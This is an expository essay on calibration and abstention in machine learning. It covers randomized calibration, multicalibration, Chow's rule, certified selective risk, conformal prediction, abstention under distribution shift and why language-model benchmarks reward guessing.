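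Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomise can get as close to calibration as they like in the long run, whatever outcomes occur. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes knowing the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the usual version of this setup hides only the forecaster's random draws from the adversary.

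A simple method shows how this is possible. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. So far, it has rained on three more of the 40% days than forecast, and on three fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster now flips a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

| | Forecast turns out to be 40% | Forecast turns out to be 50% | Average change in total miscount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Excess grows by 0.6 | Shortfall shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
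| Dry | Excess shrinks by 0.4 | Shortfall grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

The average change is the same small amount whether nature chooses rain or sunshine. Steps of 1% instead of 10% would reduce it to 0.005. If the two miscounts differ, the forecaster uses a weighted coin. Unless some forecast is exactly on target, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because a forecast of 0% can only be followed by too much rain and a forecast of 100% by too little.

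This reverses the usual connection between ignorance and randomness, because the weather might follow a strict pattern and the forecaster's answers are random only to keep Nature from exploiting them. A good calibration record also doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, since anyone who hears each day's result can get one with a randomized method. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many.

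A forecaster with real knowledge can become calibrated without losing it. Foster and Hart's simplest method replaces each forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when an expert said 70%, the next "70%" becomes 40%. The days stay grouped as the expert grouped them, and over time the Brier score is lower than the expert's by at least the expert's calibration score, whatever the weather.

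Both methods depend on learning the outcome after each forecast. A weather service learns the outcome the next day, but a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital may wait years to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

### When the data change

A model can be perfectly calibrated on old data and badly miscalibrated on new data. In Young's example with the hidden switch, the training data contain only type 0, and those records look the same with the switch in either position, so no check on them can show whether a forecast for type 1 is right. Any guarantee for new data therefore needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

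Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the damage from distribution shift. Their models predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time, which is the counterpart of calibration for intervals. They tested twelve methods on seven datasets under three conditions. In the first, the test data were a random sample of the same kind as the training data. In the second, they overlapped with the training data but leaned towards one end. In the third, they came from conditions that were rare or absent in training. The table gives the share of true values that fell inside the intervals for five of the methods.

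| Method | Same kind of data | Partial shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (widens its intervals away from the training data) | 93% | 87% | 70% |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| NGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% |
| Split conformal (sets the width from errors on held-out data) | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Gaussian process with a conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 75% |

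Under severe shift, the eleven methods that always gave an interval produced intervals that contained between 40% and 75% of the true values on average. The remaining method abstained in most cases.

In a dataset on the heating of buildings, models trained on designs with up to 25% glazing were tested on designs with 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, but the true average was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value for only 2% and 4% of the buildings. One of the methods used a conformal correction, which made little difference because its size was based on buildings for which the model was accurate.

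A model's intervals can contain the true values and still be too wide to be useful. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of values in the dataset.

Calibration can fail without a large visible change in the inputs. For a roadside pollution sensor, the models trained on data from before December 2004 and then ran on that winter's readings. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single measurement, but the Gaussian process's intervals contained only 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% for earlier hours that it had not trained on. Lawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the weather and the ageing of the sensor, which changed what a given reading meant.

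More careful tuning on old data didn't reliably help. Settings that improved the intervals on held-out training data also tended to improve them on similar data and under partial shift, but how well they did on the held-out data was almost unrelated to how well they did under severe shift (a rank correlation of 0.04). Seven datasets are too few to predict how much calibration a new system will lose, but they show that a good score on a random sample doesn't protect against that loss.

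### Calibration within groups

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary calibration concerns averages, which can conceal groups with very different results. Under partial shift, most methods in the benchmark did 5 to 10 percentage points worse in their worst group than on average. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that addresses this. It asks for calibration within every group $S$ on a chosen list, at every forecast value $v$:

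$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in S) = v$$

The groups may overlap, for example women, people over 60 and smokers.

The clinic that tests for the red marker is calibrated overall but not within groups defined by the blue marker. Among patients it gives an 80% risk, everyone with the blue marker is ill, but only half of those without it are. If the clinic gets both test results and corrects its forecasts within these groups, it gives 100% to patients with both markers, 50% to those with one and 0% to those with neither. The other clinic gets the same figures when it makes the same kind of correction, so the two no longer contradict each other about any patient.

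An algorithm can reach approximate multicalibration by repeatedly finding a group and a forecast value where the forecast is far from the observed frequency, then shifting those forecasts to that frequency. Every correction lowers the average squared error, as in Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two models, so the process must end.

Multicalibration also protects against some changes in the data. Among the patients with the red marker, 60% have the blue one as well. Suppose the clinic opens a branch in a town where only 20% do. The risk for patients with the red marker there is

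$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

The original forecast of 80% is now 20 points too high, but the corrected forecasts of 100%, 50% and 0% are still right because only the mix of groups has changed. The corrected forecasts would be wrong if the disease changed, or if the town's patients had a third marker that affected their risk and that the clinic's records lacked.

Multicalibration also covers only the groups on the list, which someone has to choose. Twenty yes-or-no features produce over a million combinations, most of which would contain too few patients to check. It doesn't ensure that forecasts are informative either. If half the people in every listed group are ill, a constant forecast of 50% satisfies it. And a patient with one marker still gets a figure that describes 400 people, even though a better test might tell some of them apart.

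### When people disagree about the answer

All these definitions compare a forecast with a correct answer. When people disagree about the answer, researchers often treat the majority's answer as correct. Baan and colleagues show that this can penalize the model one would want.

Baan and colleagues considered an ideal classifier for a dataset of sentence pairs, chosen because earlier judges were divided on them. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier's probabilities match the share of votes for each answer, so if 60 people chose "follows", it gives that answer 60%. Its accuracy is 100% by the usual standard, because its top answer is always the majority's. But people were divided, so its average confidence is only about 75% and its expected calibration error is 25 points. RoBERTa, an ordinary language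 classifier that was right on 74% of the pairs, had an error of only 14 points.

To do well on that measure, the ideal classifier would have to claim 100% confidence on questions that split people 60 to 40. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares for each question instead. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people split 60/40/0 and the model gives 85/15/0, the distance is

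$$\tfrac12\,(25 + 25 + 0) = 25 \text{ points}$$

Adjusting RoBERTa's softmax temperature, a standard way to improve calibration, reduced its expected calibration error from 14 points to 3. But its average distance from the human votes fell only from 26 points to 22. The adjustment reduced the number of very poor matches, but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

The same idea could apply to open dilemmas. Suppose 55 out of 100 people would give the kidney to Ruth and 45 to Omar. A model that chooses Ruth with 55% probability matches human opinion, but one that chooses her with 95% probability doesn't, even though it favors the majority's choice. Most of the models Dickerson and colleagues tested would probably do badly on this measure, since they went against their own usual choice much less often than people went against the majority.

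However, matching opinion is a different aim from being right. The 55% doesn't mean that Ruth has a 55% chance of being the correct choice, and the vote might reflect prejudice or a misunderstanding of the medical facts. It also depends on who is asked, since transplant surgeons, patients and the general public may divide differently. The shares are also hard to measure. Baan and colleagues note that most datasets have too few judgements per question, and that it can be hard to tell real disagreement from careless answers.

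A model that matches opinion still needs a decision rule. If it samples, it names Omar 45% of the time, which is a lottery weighted by popularity rather than by the strength of each patient's claim. If it always names the majority's choice, anyone who sees only its answers won't learn that people were almost evenly divided. It could instead report the 55 to 45 split and let the hospital choose.

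## What rules for abstaining can guarantee

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on the value of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. Chi-Keung Chow studied this trade-off in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, and a simple rule that follows from it is usually called Chow's rule.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining is worth $a$, which may be negative. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering is worth $qb - (1-q)c$ on average. This is more than $a$ when

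$$q > \frac{a+c}{b+c}$$

Take a clinic that values a right referral at 1 point, loses 9 points for a wrong one, and loses half a point of a specialist's time when the system passes her a scan. The threshold is $(-0.5+9)/(1+9) = 85\%$. At 90% confidence, answering is worth $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ points, which is better than −0.5. At 80% it is worth $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$, so the system should abstain. (The rewards of +2, −3 and 0 in Kang and colleagues' language-model experiment imply a threshold of 60%.)

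The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an urgent case is worse than making an unnecessary urgent referral, the system has to calculate the average value of each possible referral, which requires trustworthy probabilities for all the options, not only the most likely one.

The rule fails if the system is overconfident. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 70% of them. It answers, because 90% is above the threshold, and averages $0.7 - 2.7 = -2$ points per scan instead of the −0.5 it would get by abstaining. Once the clinic had checked enough of these scans, it could treat a reported 90% as 70%, but it can't do that for a new scanner whose results nobody has checked.

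The harm from a wrong answer or an unnecessary abstention can also be hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Few people could put a number on how bad an unnecessary or missed handover would be. It may be easier to choose an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many cases as it can without exceeding it.

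### Why confidence has to rank the cases

Two numbers describe a system that sometimes abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate among those:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\Pr(\text{answers and is wrong})}{\Pr(\text{answers})}$$

A system that answers 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 2%. Abstaining lowers selective risk only if the system abstains more often on cases it would get wrong than on cases it would get right, so its confidence has to be higher on easier cases.

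Calibration doesn't ensure this. Suppose three classifiers give the same answers to 1,000 cases. They are right on 98% of the easy half and 62% of the hard half, so 80% overall, but they report different levels of confidence.

| Confidence on the easy half | Confidence on the hard half | Calibrated? | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Yes | 20% |
| 98% | 62% | Yes | 2% |
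| 70% | 55% | No | 2% |

The classifier in the top row is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing which half to answer. The classifier in the bottom row is badly underconfident but still separates the halves perfectly. It would never answer with a fixed threshold of 85%, but a threshold of 60% would work well.

Many corrections for calibration raise or lower confidence without changing the order of the cases, so the same 500 cases stay at the top, with the same mistakes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and concludes that calibration alone cannot fix errors in ranking. In the example, the ideal ranking would allow 80% coverage with no mistakes.

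### A threshold with a certified error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and $m$ labelled cases not used in training, and finds a suitable threshold for the score. The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ of getting a false certificate.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Put a trial threshold at the middle case. Count the cases the classifier would answer, $n$, and its mistakes among them, $e$.
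3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk from these two counts.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold so that the classifier answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the range of possible thresholds in this way for $k$ rounds, where $k$ is $\log_2 m$ rounded up. Report the last threshold and its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the error rate $r$ at which $n$ answers would contain $e$ or fewer mistakes with a probability of only $\delta/k$:

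$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} r^j (1-r)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ corrects for trying several thresholds, each of which could look better than it is on a lucky sample. With 5,000 labelled cases there are 13 rounds. If $\delta$ is 0.001 and the classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 answered cases, the bound on its error rate is still 0.9%. Certifying an error rate of 1% would take at least 943 answered cases, even with no mistakes.

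Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this with $\delta = 0.001$ on three collections of photographs, using the highest softmax probability as the confidence score. The table gives coverage on new images for three target error rates.

| Target | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | Not needed | 60% | 65% |

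Without abstaining, the CIFAR-10 network was wrong on only about 6.5% of images. The measured error rate was below the target in all eight tests. On the harder collections, though, a 2% error rate meant abstaining on about three in four images.

If the labelled cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the selective risk is no higher than the bound with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. This probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample. If a thousand hospitals each followed the procedure with $\delta = 0.001$, we would expect at most about one of them to get a threshold with a true error rate above its bound.

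The theorem gives valid bounds for any confidence score, even a random one. With random scores, however, changing the threshold would not lower the error rate, and the bound could stay far above the target. The procedure therefore guarantees an error rate but not useful coverage.

The certificate also doesn't guarantee an error rate for each patient. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 cases, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 involve a rare disease. If it is wrong on 2% of the ordinary cases and 32% of the rare-disease cases, it makes $18 + 32 = 50$ mistakes. A certificate of 5% is then correct, but it would badly mislead a patient with the rare disease. The hospital could certify a separate threshold for that disease if it had enough labelled cases, but it could never certify one for every individual.

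### Answering with a list of options

Conformal prediction also uses labelled cases to provide a guarantee. The system gives a list of options instead of answering or abstaining, and the list is long when the system is uncertain.

Say a clinic has 99 labelled scans. It scores each scan by how badly the right referral fits the classifier's output, for instance 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to that referral. It takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new scan, it lists every referral with a score at or below the cutoff. The list contains the right referral with probability at least 90%.

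If all 100 scans come from the same source, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the right referral is on the list. In general, for $n$ labelled cases and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, though an inaccurate one will produce long lists.

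The guarantee averages over both the labelled cases and the new one (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Two clinics that each used their own 99 scans might therefore end up with lists that are right 87% and 93% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate instead applies to the particular threshold a clinic ends up with, though it can fail with small probability $\delta$.

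Exchangeability can fail even when the world has not changed. Lawal and colleagues predicted how long jet engines would last, using many readings from each engine. When they calibrated on readings from engines also used in training, a standard conformal method's 95% intervals contained only 90% of the true values for new engines. Calibrating on whole engines that the model had not seen raised this to 96%. A hospital would make the same mistake if it trained a model on patients' first scans and calibrated it on the same patients' second scans.

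If a clinic acts only when the list contains a single referral and abstains otherwise, the 90% guarantee does not carry over to the cases it acts on. Suppose 500 of 1,000 lists contain one referral and the other 500 contain all four. The long lists are always right, so all 100 permitted mistakes could be among the short ones, which would then be wrong 20% of the time.

### Controlling an average loss

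*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from missed answers to other losses. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never rise as the threshold $\theta$ rises. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on labelled case $i$, the rule chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_n(\theta) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 is the worst possible loss on the new case. If the cases are exchangeable, the average loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$, where the average is again over both the labelled cases and the new one.

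To see why, suppose we also knew the new case's loss and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases was at most $\alpha$. Each case was equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss at that threshold would be at most $\alpha$. The actual rule uses the largest possible loss for the new case, so its threshold is never lower than that one. Since a higher threshold can't increase the loss, the guarantee also holds for the actual rule.

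Suppose the loss is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. With 999 labelled cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, the rule is to use the lowest threshold that leaves at most 49 wrong answers. The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, so a system that answers only a fifth of them could be wrong on 25% of the cases it answers and still satisfy it.

The proof doesn't work for selective risk itself, which can go up when the threshold does. If a classifier's most confident answer is wrong, raising the threshold until only that answer remains gives a selective risk of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control* shows with an artificial example how the rule can fail when losses go up and down. At each of many thresholds, the loss on every case is an independent toss of the same biased coin. With enough thresholds, one of them will have few losses on the labelled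 cases by luck, and the rule will choose it, even though its true average loss is the same as the others'.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if the choice of threshold is stable. Let $K$ be the largest number of places that the threshold moves, in the ranking by confidence, when any one case is left out. The argument then limits selective risk to about

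$$\alpha + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{(n+1) \times \text{coverage}}$$

for $\alpha$ below one half. (The published formula does not divide by coverage, but the step from all cases to answered cases seems to require it.) With 999 labelled cases, a target of 5%, 50% coverage and an average $K$ of 5, the limit is 6.9%. $K$ tends to be small when confidence ranks the cases well. It can be large when the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, because one case can then move the threshold a long way.

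Another remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that this restores the original guarantee but overstates the loss, so the resulting threshold may be stricter than necessary.

### When new cases come from somewhere else

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a hospital has certified a selective risk of 5%, and then 10% of the cases its system answers start to come from a new clinic, where it is wrong half the time. The error rate becomes

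$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 9.5\%$$

The hospital's certificate would still show 5%. A fixed threshold protects against errors on the new cases only if the system is less confident about them. It often is, but if a classifier labels unfamiliar scans "healthy" with 98% confidence, those answers will pass almost any threshold.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model trained to abstain can make more errors when the test data differ from its training data. The researchers trained SelectiveNet, a network designed to abstain, on eight handwritten lower-case letters. On new letters of the same kind, it abstained on 21% and was wrong on 0.02% of the rest. When half of the letters were capitals, it abstained on 46% and was wrong on 0.81% of the rest, which is still low.

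For another test, the researchers found one image of each letter that a different classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel very slightly changed. SelectiveNet abstained on only 24% of the cases in this test and was wrong on 77% of the rest. (Goldwasser and colleagues describe the test set as half ordinary letters. That would cap the error rate at about two-thirds, so the 77% probably covers the copies alone.)

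If the change in the mix of cases is known, a system can give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones. The weighted conformal method that Lawal and colleagues tested also gives the new case a weight. When that case is unlike all the labelled cases, its weight dominates and the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to abstaining. The guarantee holds if the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones, the weights are correct, and the relation between inputs and answers has not changed.

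Under severe shift, this method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and the reliability of its remaining answers varied. On jet engines with a new type of fault, it abstained on 37% of cases, and its intervals contained 97% of the true values for the rest. For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered only 3% of cases, and its intervals contained 67% of the true values.

Exact weights did not make the method answer more often. Under partial shift, it abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. It abstained mainly when too few labelled cases resembled the new ones.

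### Abstaining under any shift

Goldwasser and colleagues ask what a learner can guarantee if new inputs may differ from the training data in any way. Without further help it can guarantee very little, because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. They therefore let the learner abstain and see a large unlabeled sample of the new inputs. For example, a hospital could collect a month of scans from a new machine before deciding which ones to classify.

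They also assume that the correct labels follow one fixed rule, both in training and afterwards, and that this rule belongs to a known class, such as all straight-line boundaries. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Find a rule in the class that fits all the training labels. This is the classifier.
2. Search for another rule that also fits all the training labels but disagrees with the classifier on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the new inputs.
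3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining inputs until there is no such rule.

When Rejectron stops, the classifier can be wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the sampled new inputs. The true rule also fits the training labels, so if the classifier disagreed with it on more inputs than that, the search would have found the true rule or another rule that fits the labels and disagrees on more than a share $\epsilon$. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Rejectron searches for disagreement, while an ensemble that abstains relies on its members happening to disagree.

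In Young's example, where a hidden switch determines the labels of type 1 inputs, one rule would give them all the label 0 and another would give them all the label 1. Both fit the training data, which contain only type 0, so Rejectron would abstain on type 1. (The example would need a fixed rule for type 0 as well, instead of coin flips.)

For $n$ training examples and $n$ unlabelled new inputs, the guarantee is that with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the classifier answers wrongly on at most $2\epsilon$ of new cases and abstains on at most $\epsilon$ of familiar ones, where

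$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class of rules is: it is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For straight-line boundaries with nine features, $d$ is 10. With 100,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee allows errors on 20% of new cases and abstention on 10% of familiar ones. With ten million of each, it allows about 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

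The guarantee puts no fixed limit on how often the classifier abstains on new cases. The abstention rate can exceed the rate on familiar cases by as much as the statistical distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they don't overlap. If 30% of the new cases come from an entirely different source, the classifier may have to abstain on all of those. The error rate is also measured over all new cases, including those the classifier doesn't answer, so a classifier that answers only 10% of them and gets 2% of the total wrong is wrong on a fifth of its answers.

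The assumption of a fixed rule is demanding because the right label for the same input can change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a change in the law on which images are illegal. Also, if the best rule in the class is wrong on 2% of cases, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both errors on new inputs and abstentions on familiar ones below 5%. Large neural networks pose a further difficulty because they can represent so many rules that, for almost any unfamiliar input, some of the rules that fit the training data will disagree.

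In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler method. They trained a second model to tell training inputs from new ones and abstained on the inputs it most clearly identified as new. On the handwritten letters, the method produced few errors and rejected mostly capitals and altered copies. SelectiveNet processed each image separately, so it couldn't detect that 3,000 of them were nearly identical.

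### When cases arrive one at a time

Many systems have to respond to each case before they see the next. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary may insert any number of unusual ones. The learner doesn't know which cases were inserted. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only on ordinary cases. As in Goldwasser and colleagues' model, a fixed rule from a known class determines all the labels, including those of the inserted cases.

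A learner can keep track of all the rules that fit the labels so far. For each new case, it measures how much uncertainty would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both amounts are large, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty. Each mistake then removes much of the uncertainty, so the learner can't make many mistakes.

If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases in advance, this works extremely well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that over $T$ cases it can make at most

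$$\frac{d\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes, with no more than two wrongful abstentions on average. For a million cases and $d = 10$, that is at most 480 mistakes, however many cases the adversary inserts.

Without this advance knowledge, the learner must trade mistakes against wrongful abstentions. Yu and Blanchard prove that for some very simple classes and a million cases, an adversary can force any learner to make either 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful abstentions on average. Blanchard and colleagues determined this trade-off up to constant factors for adversaries that choose their cases in advance. A learner can keep mistakes to about $T^{\alpha}$ if it accepts about $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. With $d=1$ and a million cases, it could have roughly 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 wrongful abstentions.

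Guarantees are harder to give against an adversary that reacts to the learner's behaviour. The two papers give them for certain classes, including straight-line boundaries, but Yu and Blanchard leave the general case open. Blanchard and colleagues also cover learners that don't find out the right label after abstaining, just as a bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

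It is less clear that abstaining on unusual cases should go unpenalized. Nobody is harmed when a system abstains on a fake image inserted by an attacker. But a patient with a new disease is also an unusual case, and may need an answer more than other patients do.

### Stopping partway through a task

A system that acts in the world has to decide when to stop as well as when to answer. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a program that learns by imitating an expert and then must work in an environment that responds differently, such as a self-driving car that has trained only on dry, sunny roads and meets a blizzard.

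The learner gets full recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the old environment. From the new environment it gets only the situations the expert encountered, as in dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering. The aim is a program that rarely stops in the old environment and, in the new one, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses one policy (a rule for acting) that fits the expert's recorded actions, along with a small group of others that also fit. The program follows the chosen policy as long as every policy in the group would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

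A small group of checks is enough. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random from the same collection and use 19 as checks on the remaining one. By symmetry, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to depart from the chosen policy, so the remaining one departs before all 19 checks at most 5% of the time. The expert's own policy is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some way of choosing the checks works for every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's.

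The number of checks doesn't depend on how long the task is. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require a number of recordings that grows with the square of the task's length. The improved result assumes that the total loss on a task stays limited however long the task takes. The basic version also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

Needing footage of the expert in the new environment is a serious limitation, because someone must already have driven through the blizzard. The model also leaves out what happens after the program stops. Goel and colleagues imagine the car pulling over safely, but a car that stops on a motorway in a blizzard may be in more danger than one that keeps going slowly.

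### When not answering is a decision

Chow's rule can take account of this danger, because $a$ is the value of whatever happens after the system abstains. During the day, the clinic's specialist looks at the scan within the hour, and abstaining costs half a point. If nobody can look at it until morning and the delay costs 6 points on average, the threshold falls from 85% to

$$\frac{-6+9}{1+9} = 30\%$$

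If waiting is as bad as a wrong referral, the threshold is zero and the system should always give its best guess. A threshold certified for a 2% error rate would not change at night, because the certificate doesn't depend on what happens to the patients the system doesn't answer.

The value of handing a case over is easy to overestimate, because the scans the system passes on are mostly hard ones. Suppose the specialist is right on 93% of all scans, and the clinic deducts 0.8 points per scan for her time. On the clinic's scale, passing her a typical scan is worth $0.93 - 0.63 - 0.8 = -0.5$. If she is right on only 80% of the scans she is passed, abstaining is worth $0.8 - 1.8 - 0.8 = -1.8$, and the threshold should be 72% instead of 85%. It should be lower still if she gets so many scans that urgent cases have to wait.

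Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may abstain more often on people who are underrepresented in its training data, and that developers may use abstention as an excuse not to collect better data. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. For instance, a lender could make its model appear unsure about people from one neighbourhood and use that as a reason to turn them away. As part of a defence, Rabanser proposes checking the model's calibration, because false uncertainty makes the model underconfident.

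Chow's rule gives no threshold for an open dilemma, because there is no probability of being right to compare with one. A system can still decline to choose between Ruth and Omar, and that may be the best option if a committee is ready to decide. But a donated kidney doesn't keep for long. If the hospital's default is to offer it to whoever has waited longest, a system that abstains has in effect chosen Omar. If there is no default and the committee can't meet in time, neither patient gets the kidney, which is worse than either choice on any view that gives weight to their claims. The hospital should therefore settle beforehand who decides if the system abstains, and by what deadline, with a lottery between the two patients if no one decides in time.

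## Whether language models notice their limits and abstain

The rules in the previous section compare a confidence score with a threshold. Chatbots usually have no such outside check. They abstain by writing "I don't know", which they do only if their training and the prompt have made these words more probable than an answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the guessing to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They estimate how many such facts a model will lack by counting those that appear only once in its training text. A version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

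Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we delete one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. So if we added one more statement from the same source, there would be about a 20% chance that it gave the birthday of someone whose birthday wasn't already in the text. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate.

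For somebody new, a model can only guess among 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, one that has had only pretraining, to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays in this example. Their theorem gives a slightly lower figure. If $s$ is the share of statements that appear only once and $N$ is the number of statements, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

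With the numbers above and $\delta = 0$, the error rate is at least 18%. This rate is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so questions about famous people count for more.

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text. Suppose a model gives the right date for the 80% of cases it has seen and says "I don't know" for the rest. It makes no errors, but the text always gives a date, so $\delta$ is 20% and the bound falls below zero. Pretraining tends to reduce $\delta$, because whenever it isn't zero, the model could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A well-trained base model therefore guesses instead of saying "I don't know".

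Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when $\delta$ is small, but calibration in this sense describes how well the model imitates text. The model that says "I don't know" could still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense about the dates it gives. The theorem therefore doesn't show that chatbots must make things up. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up.

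Developers could teach a model to abstain after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

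For example, two models might each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 40 more right and scores 640, so it ranks higher even though it gives 360 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" would score 0, so by Chow's rule a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The model that guesses then scores $640 - 1{,}080 = -440$, and the one that abstains still scores 600. Kalai and colleagues want to change the established benchmarks this way because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence by comparison.

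### Objections to changing the scores

Any particular confidence target is somewhat arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that when the instructions state the target, answering whenever confidence exceeds it is the best behavior for every target. This argument works only if models can follow a stated target.

The new score also combines how much a model knows with how readily it abstains. At a target of 75%, a model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time scores $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ per question, which is worse than the 0 a model gets by always abstaining. But someone who can easily check answers would much rather have the first model. Publishing coverage and selective risk separately would let users decide how to weigh errors against abstentions.

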